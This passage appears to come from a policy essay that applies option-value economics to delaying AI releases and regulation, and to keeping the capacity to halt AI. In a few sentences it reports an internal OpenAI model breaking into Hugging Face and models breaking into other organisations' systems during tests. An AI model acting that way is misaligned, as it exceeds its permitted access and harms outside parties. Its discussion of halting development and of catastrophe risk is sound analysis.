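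The regulator must be able to observe the level of the technology and stop the developer from exceeding the cap. For a hosted model, the regulator might count customers. A company's internal use of a model is much harder to observe, and a cap on customers would not have restricted the internal OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The theoretical model also has only one developer, so no competitor can race ahead while that developer waits.

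A less obvious assumption is that what people know depends only on the date and the current level of use, not on how long use has been at that level. Under this assumption, a country that kept use at 10 percent for nine years and then raised it to 50 percent would immediately know as much as if half the population had used the technology all along. That may be reasonable for learning whether a model can design a pathogen, but not for learning about slow harms, such as whether ten years of reliance on AI weakens people's skills.

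Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

### Staged releases in 2026

Developers were already releasing some models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the pilots in their model. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found such voluntary restraint implausible.

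OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that it would start with "a small group of trusted partners" and had told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. This sequence is close to the two-stage rule and differs mainly in who took part. Using trusted partners is a sensible way to limit damage during a pilot, but they are the people least likely to reveal how others would misuse the model.

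Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that an executive order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. If a year's delay keeps 90 percent of a release's value, a 30-day delay keeps about 99 percent. For a model with a 2 percent chance of harm, even a perfect test did not justify waiting a year, but any review that catches more than about 13 percent of harmful models justifies waiting 30 days. If a year's delay would instead lose 30 percent of the release's value, the review would have to catch about 46 percent. Whether evaluators can catch that many in a month is harder to answer, and probably depends on how much they prepared before the model arrived.

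In both economic models, the developer knows what rule it faces, but in 2026 the rules were hard to find out. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, four members of Congress from both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to a statement by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), still included questions about which agencies and officials decide on a model's release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

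Some secrecy about tests is reasonable, since a developer who has seen a test could train a model to pass it. But if the criteria for a decision are secret, outsiders can't tell whether any test result would have changed the decision, so they can't tell whether the delay had any option value.

### Approval and speed limits in Congress

Proposals to make testing compulsory predate these episodes. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers using more than a certain amount of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

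By December 2026 there were three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This requirement matches the second stage of the rule that Guerreiro and colleagues derive. The regulator could add the first stage, a pilot, by approving limited releases as well as full ones and learning from them. Otherwise, all the evidence would have to come from tests before release.

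Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. A July version, since revised by Trahan, defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Such a definition suits cyberattacks and pathogens but would miss harm that builds up gradually as more people use a system, the kind of harm that a limit on scaling is well suited to control.

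The closest thing to a speed limit is in the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House from both parties outlined in November. Under the bill, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public use. This would partly meet the requirement that the regulator can observe the level of capabilities, including those customers never see. A statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

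In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, however, companies would specify the bounds as well as keep to them, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee depends on a cap that the regulator derives from society's interests. A developer that gives little weight to harm would propose looser bounds, so the result would depend on how willing the regulator was to reject them.

Capability is also hard to cap directly. In the model, the developer picks a capability level and stops there, but a real developer finds out how capable a system is only by training and testing it, and may overshoot. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but the regulator would have to keep revising them as better methods let developers get more capability from the same inputs.

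Timing may be the biggest gap. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the law would allow emergency halts but set no speed limit. By comparison, Anthropic moved from Mythos to Mythos 5 in about two months.

Legislation unveiled in September would go further and ban artificial superintelligence permanently (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This is effectively a cap of zero that stays fixed whatever the evidence. An adaptive limit could also stay at zero for many years, but only while the regulator would still hold back given the current evidence. Anyone defending a permanent ban has to argue that no future evidence could justify going ahead, or that no government could be trusted to judge that evidence properly.

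## Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting preserves the choice to act later, but it can also cause permanent losses. If a benign AI model would speed up medical research, a year's delay means some people die whom the model would have saved. A developer or country that stops may lose its lead and never regain it. And a government may never lift a restriction it introduced for one year. So showing that a release can't be undone isn't enough to justify delaying it.

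### The break-even delay

In the release example, the delay factor k must account for all of these losses. If the year's research reveals whether the model is harmful, waiting is worth k × 0.8 × 10 = 8k. Releasing today is worth 2, so waiting is better if k exceeds 0.25. With a test that catches half of all harmful models, waiting is worth 5k and is better if k exceeds 0.4, so the government could lose more than half of the model's value by waiting and still be right to wait.

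That margin is wide only because the model has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. The table shows how quickly the margin narrows for safer models. The last two columns give the longest delay worth accepting if the test result arrives at the end of the delay and the value of release shrinks by 10 percent a year.

| Chance of harm | k needed, perfect test | k needed, test that catches half | Longest delay, perfect test | Longest delay, test that catches half |
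|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 13 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 7 months | 4 months |

If release instead loses 30 percent of its value each year, the longest delays in the top row fall to 3.9 and 2.6 years.

The table assumes that delay reduces the harm from a bad release as much as the benefit from a good one. This overstates the value of waiting when delay loses lives or a lead, because a patient's death this year doesn't make a harmful model less harmful next year. If delay reduces only the benefits, waiting for the weaker test is worth 8k − 3, and k has to exceed about 0.63, rather than 0.4, to justify waiting.

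The same calculation can include the risk that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. Suppose that with probability z the government never lifts its one-year restriction, whatever the tests show. With k back at 0.9 and a perfect test, waiting is worth 7.2 × (1 − z), which is more than the 2 from release today unless z exceeds 72 percent. But if the model has only a 5 percent chance of being harmful, release today is worth 8 and waiting is worth 8.55 × (1 − z), so a z of just over 6 percent makes release the better choice. The fear of a permanent ban is therefore a much stronger objection to delaying a model that is probably safe than to delaying one that looks dangerous.

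### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Economists have studied opposing irreversibilities most closely in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But the cuts require expensive equipment, and nobody can recover its cost if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. In the older example of a dam that would flood a valley, both irreversible losses favour waiting, because nobody can restore the valley or recover the money spent building the dam.

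Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, reduces the problem to two decisions. Governments first choose between cutting emissions sharply and staying close to business as usual for two decades. In 2020, once they know how much damage warming does, they choose whether to stabilise carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. In the central case, the damage has a 10 percent chance of being 7.8 times as high as it otherwise would be.

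Ha-Duong valued the information that arrives in 2020 at 2.89 percent of a year's gross world product after early cuts and 2.64 percent after delay. It is worth more after early cuts because the lower ceiling is then still fairly cheap to reach. The difference of 0.25 percent, about $50 billion, is the option value of cutting early. This value roughly halved the extra cost of early cuts, from 0.51 percent of gross world product without learning to 0.26 percent with it. The environmental irreversibility therefore prevailed, but delay was still slightly cheaper.

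Early cuts had a positive option value in six of Ha-Duong's ten cases. In the other four they were already the cheaper policy, and learning reduced their advantage. The most extreme of these four cases used a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 4. Governments that had cut early would then aim for the lower ceiling whatever they learned, so the information was worth nothing to them, while those that had delayed could still use it. Early cuts therefore had a large negative option value but were still the better policy by a wide margin, so which irreversibility prevails does not determine which policy is better.

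Learning didn't reverse the decision in any of the ten cases. Ha-Duong attributed this to allowing only two near-term policies, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the release example also has only two options and learning does reverse the choice there. It can do so because the two options are nearly equal in value before anyone takes learning into account.

Other models give different answers. Ha-Duong's review of earlier work included one model in which uncertainty raised the best emission cuts by about half, another in which sunk investment mattered more, and a third in which learning made little difference. A later numerical study, Fisher and Narain's *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), found that sunk costs reduce the best level of early investment in abatement by more than the persistence of greenhouse gases raises it. Investment should also be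 higher if the risk of damage grows with the stock of gases, but this effect was also weaker than that of sunk costs.

The climate studies give no general rule about which side should prevail, but they show the need to compare how much people could still use new information after each choice. AI is in one respect closer to the dam than to the climate, because most of the unrecoverable money goes into training models and building data centres, which is a reason to wait before going ahead. The irreversible losses from waiting are mainly lost time and lost lives.

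### Waiting while people die

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, has made the most detailed calculation of what delay costs in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. They have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, its medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching it at once gives people more expected years than never launching it as long as

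(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

so a risk of up to 97 percent would be acceptable. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

That is a now-or-never comparison, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. A year's wait lowers the chance of a fatal launch, but 2.5 percent of people die during it. Let p be the current risk, r the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula amounts to launching when p has fallen to

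(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this threshold is about 19 percent. If it halves every year, waiting achieves more, so the threshold is about 3 percent. The table shows some of the resulting delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
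| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work of reducing it, so a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the delay while the risk barely drops.

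The results depend on how people value the future. Discounting future years by 3 percent makes extra centuries of life less attractive, so the delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it grows from nothing to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, both delays disappear.

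Bostrom advises moving quickly to build the system and slowly to deploy it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He thinks the best time for a pause is probably just before launch, when researchers can study the finished system. In a version of his model where safety work progresses very fast for the first few months of that period and then slows down, the best pause for a 20 percent initial risk lasts between zero and 16 months, depending on the scenario.

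In most of these calculations, waiting is valuable because it makes the system safer. Quasi-option value, the value of learning before an irreversible choice, appears only when Bostrom adds safety tests and lets the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another they lengthen it from 3.9 to 5.1. They raise expected welfare in both, because people launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

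### Whose losses count

The short delays depend on a simplification that makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The formula uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, because it assumes 40 years of remaining life and a constant risk of death instead of one that rises with age. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the difference is still large.

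Critics have mostly objected to what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct, and to the many people who care about them. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, while Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

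Adding up years of life can also favor an unequal exchange. Bostrom notes that the risk could be read as the expected share of people who die. The first calculation would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would consider that monstrous, even though it raises the average lifespan.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the comparison with risky surgery leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Another reader asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary medical research will extend lives without superintelligence. That chance matters because Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough of this kind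 could justify a much longer delay.

Whose losses we count can matter more than any number in the calculation. Damon Binder's earlier essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. In this model, the best time to launch is when waiting another year would increase the chance of success by a percentage no larger than the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, and the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 percent. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever, because something else could destroy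 humanity in the meantime.

These arguments apply much less to the open-weight release of an ordinary model. A developer that withholds the weights can still let medical researchers use the model on its servers, so most patients who would benefit don't have to wait.

### How much safety a pause buys

Bostrom's main calculations assume that a finished system does no harm until someone launches it. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal use only, so a system can cause trouble before its release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes this danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe, into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability and continues for as long as people run it. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows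 yet.

Developers who slow down take the same steps over a longer time, so the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard grows. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the current model goes on running. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if people use the time to learn how to make models safer. Gan measures the value of a month's pause as

m × A − w,

where m is the continuous monthly rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds w. (This assumes that the developer later resumes at the old speed. If its computing power keeps growing, it can pass through the dangerous later stages faster, which may reduce the total risk.)

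Gan's numerical scenario covers 18 months of very fast progress, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.086, and the first model's own hazard is only 0.00235 a month. The value of a month's pause at the start is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the transition remains in which new safety knowledge could reduce the hazard.

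Gan's scenario gives some reason to doubt Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. In it, a 12-month pause at the start, during which the developer moves its research computing power to safety work, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Even then, the best pause, which starts in month 9, leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

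Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival. If delay did no harm, no limit would be needed and the question would be easy, because the regulator could wait until the models were safe enough.

Under one policy that can keep both promises, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so progressing at the original speed takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

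The policy works only if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, and the 8 percent risk applies at exactly that productivity. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive, no policy can keep both promises. A developer that slowed down just enough to respect the ceiling would be 25 months late if research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. Both delays are much longer than the 12-month lead, so if safety research is weak, keeping to a strict risk limit would cause a large and perhaps irreversible loss of position.

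Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan takes the 75 percent from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, derives the productivity from the same judgments, and says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability of catastrophe ranges from 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would not by itself change the productivity the policy requires, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

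Better evidence about how productive safety research is would be very valuable in this scenario. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed value could keep both promises with a policy that loses 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13. So anyone who proposes a pause should say how much safer the research will make later models, as well as what we will learn about the current one.

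### Should legislators wait too?

Legislators can also pass a law too early. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies real options to AI bills. Rinehart argues that regulators hold an option to act later, when they will know which problems have appeared, and that passing a poorly designed law now gives up some of that option's value. This is a reply to the common worry that technology moves faster than the law. Waiting need not leave a legal gap, because governments can already use consumer protection law, product recalls, the courts and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI.

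The argument assumes that legislators would find a law hard to repeal or amend, an assumption Rinehart doesn't defend. If they could easily change the law, passing it wouldn't give up the option to act later. Some laws may well be hard to change. Rinehart observes that companies often want federal rules because they reduce legal risk, and companies that have already paid to comply may oppose repeal. But not having a law can also create resistance to change. Firms that have built their products on freely available models would have strong reason to oppose a later restriction on publishing them.

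For open weights, failing to act is the harder mistake to reverse. Legislators can repeal a needless restriction, even if it takes years, but they can't recall a harmful model, and neither can a regulator with the power to recall products. If developers will publish a model this year unless a law stops them, waiting to legislate amounts to allowing its release, which is worth 2 in the example. A law that requires a year of testing with a perfect test is worth 3.6, even with a 50% chance that it becomes a permanent ban.

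Rinehart's case is stronger where the harm is unlikely or easy to correct. For a model with a 5 percent chance of being harmful, the same law would be worth about 4.3, compared with 8 from immediate release. If a hosted AI tool for screening job applicants turns out to be biased, the company using it can switch it off and a court can award damages. A badly written law on hiring software could outlast the problem it was meant to solve.

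Legislators have also learned a good deal by waiting. A law passed in February 2025, when Rinehart wrote, might well have covered only models that companies offered to the public. The incidents of 2026 showed that models can break into other organisations' systems during a company's own tests, which is one of the main problems and one that such a law could have missed. By December 2026, the draft SAFE AI Act included evaluations before internal use.

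But much of that information reached legislators only because developers chose to disclose it, sometimes months late. A law that requires developers to report incidents can help legislators learn more while they wait, without stopping anyone from using AI. Suppose such a law raises the share of harmful models that tests catch from 50 to 60 percent. In the release example, that is worth 5.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 for a single model. If the law costs 0.05 a year and nobody can repeal it for ten years, it costs at most 0.5, so it is worth passing despite being hard to undo. But a law that bans a use of AI may prevent people from learning whether that use is harmful.

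Legislators who wait for clear evidence also need to allow for the time a new law takes to work. If the law had a lead time like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, developers could keep taking irreversible steps long after Congress acted, unless an emergency order stopped them. Hiring and training evaluators in advance would shorten that delay without yet restricting any model.

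## Keeping, mothballing or dismantling capacity

A government that hires evaluators in advance has to pay them every year, even if no law ever gives them anything to enforce. A government without evaluators saves that money but can't start testing models as soon as it wants to. The option to act later depends on people, equipment and legal powers, which cost money to maintain. Getting rid of them can be nearly as hard to undo as publishing a model's weights.

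### Staying open at a loss

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays to start up, may also pay to shut down, and sells at a price that moves unpredictably. An idle firm has the option to start. Once it starts, it has the option to stop, and if it stops, it regains the option to start.

Suppose a firm has running costs of 10 a year and, once closed, would have to spend 20 to reopen. Its revenue is 9 this year, and from next year on it will be either 12 or 6 a year, with equal chances. Average revenue is therefore 9, and a forecast based on it shows a loss every year. But if revenue rises to 12, the firm will make a profit of 2 a year forever, which is worth 22 at a discount rate of 10 percent, so a closed firm would pay the 20 to reopen. Staying open this year loses 1 but gives the firm an even chance of avoiding that payment next year, which is worth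 about 9 today. The firm should therefore stay open this year, and close next year if revenue falls.

Dixit derived one price at which an idle firm should start and another at which an active firm should stop. The starting price is higher than the firm's running costs plus the interest on its start-up cost. The stopping price is lower than its running costs minus the interest on its closing cost. When the price is between the two, idle firms should stay idle and active firms should stay active, so two firms that differ only in their pasts can be right to make opposite choices. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that even small sunk costs produce a significant amount of it.

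A firm may also be able to mothball its operation, as a shipowner does by laying up a ship. Mothballing costs less than running the ship, and restarting costs less than buying a new one. But *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (2018) considers a firm that can never return after it leaves the market, and finds that mothballing pays only if prices are uncertain enough and their trend is high enough. Under those conditions, a firm producing at a loss may leave if the price falls and, surprisingly, mothball if the price rises. Presumably it pays to preserve an idle operation only when the prospects of using it again are good.

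### What upkeep is worth

In a hypothetical example, a government has a team that tests AI models and a probability p of needing it in any given year. Keeping the team for another year costs 1, and rebuilding it would cost 20. Ignoring discounting and the harm done while the government rebuilds, keeping the team for the coming year saves money on average if p exceeds 5 percent.

The government might instead mothball the team by maintaining its laboratory and records for 0.2 a year, and pay 5 to bring it back. Suppose that rebuilding from nothing takes four years, reviving a mothballed team takes six months, and society loses 20 for each year that it needs the team and doesn't have it. The table shows the cheapest choice for each range of p, including these losses.

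| Cheapest choice | Counting money only | Counting harm during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disband the team | p below 1.3% | p below 0.2% |
| Mothball it | p from 1.3% to 16% | p from 0.2% to 5.3% |
| Keep it running | p above 16% | p above 5.3% |

If mothballing is impossible, the government should keep the team whenever p exceeds 1 percent, because disbanding it risks a total loss of 100.

A government that never had such a team faces a stricter test. Building one now ties up 20, which at 5 percent interest costs another 1 a year on top of the upkeep. It also saves only the 80 of harm, because the government would have to spend the 20 anyway once the need arose. So it should build in advance only if p exceeds 2.5 percent. At a p of 2 percent, a government should keep a team it already has but not build one from scratch. If news can change p, both governments have reason to wait longer before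 they switch, and the gap between their thresholds widens. A capacity worth keeping is therefore not necessarily worth building, unless building it takes so long that the harm in the meantime would be very large.

### Evaluators and legal powers

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers that are flexible enough. Private employers can offer these experts orders of magnitude more pay. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. A government that disbanded such a body would lose its staff's experience and its working relations with developers, and would probably need several years to restore them.

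The American body has survived one change of government. *The Law of Stop* (2026) traces its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 through a reorganisation in 2025, and reports that by May 2026 the arrangement also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI.

After President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the government abandoned a proposed rule that would have made developers report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Scrapping it saved so little work that keeping it would have been worthwhile even if the government was unlikely to need the information. Reviving it could be difficult because critics disputed its legal basis, and Congress, which enacted only 27 bills in 2023, passes few laws that could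 provide a new one.

Governments can also dismantle legal powers before using them. A proposal in June 2025 would have barred American states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it.

A power that remains in law may still need updating. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

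### The means to halt training

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that people who disagree about whether to halt AI development should still want an "Off Switch", its term for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping development on demand. *The Law of Stop* reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development.

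Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded possible measures by how ready they are. Inspecting data centres and tracking chip shipments face no technical obstacles, but there are no working prototypes of chips that report their location or prevent forbidden uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect chip controls that could withstand a capable government to take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

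This option can disappear without anyone deciding to dismantle it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how that could happen as untracked chips spread, developers learn to train large models on scattered hardware, and AI takes over AI research. Scher and colleagues add that better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. They think governments could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. At that rate, a training project that requires 10,000 chips today would require fewer than 100 in a little over four years. A government that waits until controls are obviously needed before it starts building them may finish too late.

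A government must also be able to restart AI after stopping it, but *The Law of Stop* finds that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to do this. A government that doesn't know how it would lift a halt has more reason to fear imposing one.

### Skills and fallback systems

An order to switch off an AI system does little good if a hospital can't work without it. The remedies in *The Law of Stop* include fallbacks that don't depend on AI. The most important fallback is often people who can still do the job. Some of the best evidence on whether they lose that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

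In a Polish study, specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations during the three months before an AI tool arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in examinations done without the tool, according to Scientific American. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

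A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before and 27.2 percent after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either direction. The trial was too small to settle the matter, since the margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23 percent.

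Practising without AI would maintain the skill, but doctors would miss more adenomas while practising. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If doctors did a tenth of their examinations unaided, they would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more patients per hundred. Even if this practice prevented the whole six-point loss in the Polish study, it would be worthwhile only if the AI was unavailable at least about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals, but it suggests that hospitals should look for ways to practise that miss fewer adenomas, perhaps using recorded examinations.

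A stronger reason to maintain the skill is that a running AI can be wrong. Sánchez reports experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Rebuilding the skill could also be slow if new doctors never learn to work unaided. Pedersen and colleagues counted a doctor as experienced only after 1,000 colonoscopies, which probably takes years.

### Chips and researchers under a moratorium

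People who want to halt AI development have to decide what to do with the capacity to resume it. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt, would mothball part of this capacity. It would ban the largest training runs and require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, and the income would pay for part of the upkeep. Nobody could destroy chips without supervision, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

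As an alternative, Scher and colleagues considered dismantling both the chips and the industry that makes them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. But if people learned how to build advanced AI safely, they would face the same delay.

Suppose that resuming would be worth 1 a year, and that there is an even chance that research will one day justify it. If destroying the chips would delay resumption by ten years, the expected loss is 5. If a secret breakout would cause harm of 100, destroying the chips is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a breakout by more than 5 percentage points. If the harm would be 1,000, the threshold falls to half a percentage point. Scher and colleagues fear extinction but still chose to keep the chips, because they hope inspections would prevent a breakout and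 want people to keep benefiting from existing AI.

Stored chips become more dangerous if factories keep adding to them. In a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months to less than 6 during a two-year pause. Growing stocks also shorten the dangerous stages after a lawful restart, so in Gan's scenario even a pause in which nobody learns anything lowers total risk if it starts in roughly the first 13 months. A later pause raises the risk. This result assumes that danger grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster, rushing to catch up could make things worse. Barnett and colleagues describe an intermediate policy of halting the production of new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify the halt, and it would limit the stockpile without destroying chips already in use.

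Research teams are harder to preserve than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they would ban, and their halt might last for decades. Published papers would survive, but people would retire or change fields and take their practical knowledge with them. Rebuilding a team might take a few years if its former members could return, and much longer after a generation. The draft would let researchers continue with narrower uses such as self-driving cars, which would preserve some of the skills. Safety researchers would also have to keep working, because one suggested condition for lifting the halt is that their field has solved problems successfully for years.

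### The weights of retired models

AI developers make a similar choice when they replace a model. They can keep serving it to customers, store its weights or delete them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The stated aim is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", and the reasons include research and the speculative possibility that models have interests.

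Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app and to developers who request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Nobody could exactly rebuild a model after its weights were deleted, because training involves chance and retraining would produce a somewhat different model. Retraining a large model is also expensive. If researchers discover a new kind of misbehaviour, they can check older models for it only if somebody kept the weights. However, someone might steal stored weights. This risk hardly matters for an obsolete chatbot, but for a model that could help people build weapons, it may be the largest drawback of keeping the weights, and deletion may be the better choice.

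### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose a general strategy that they call "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build up the information, staff and authority to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

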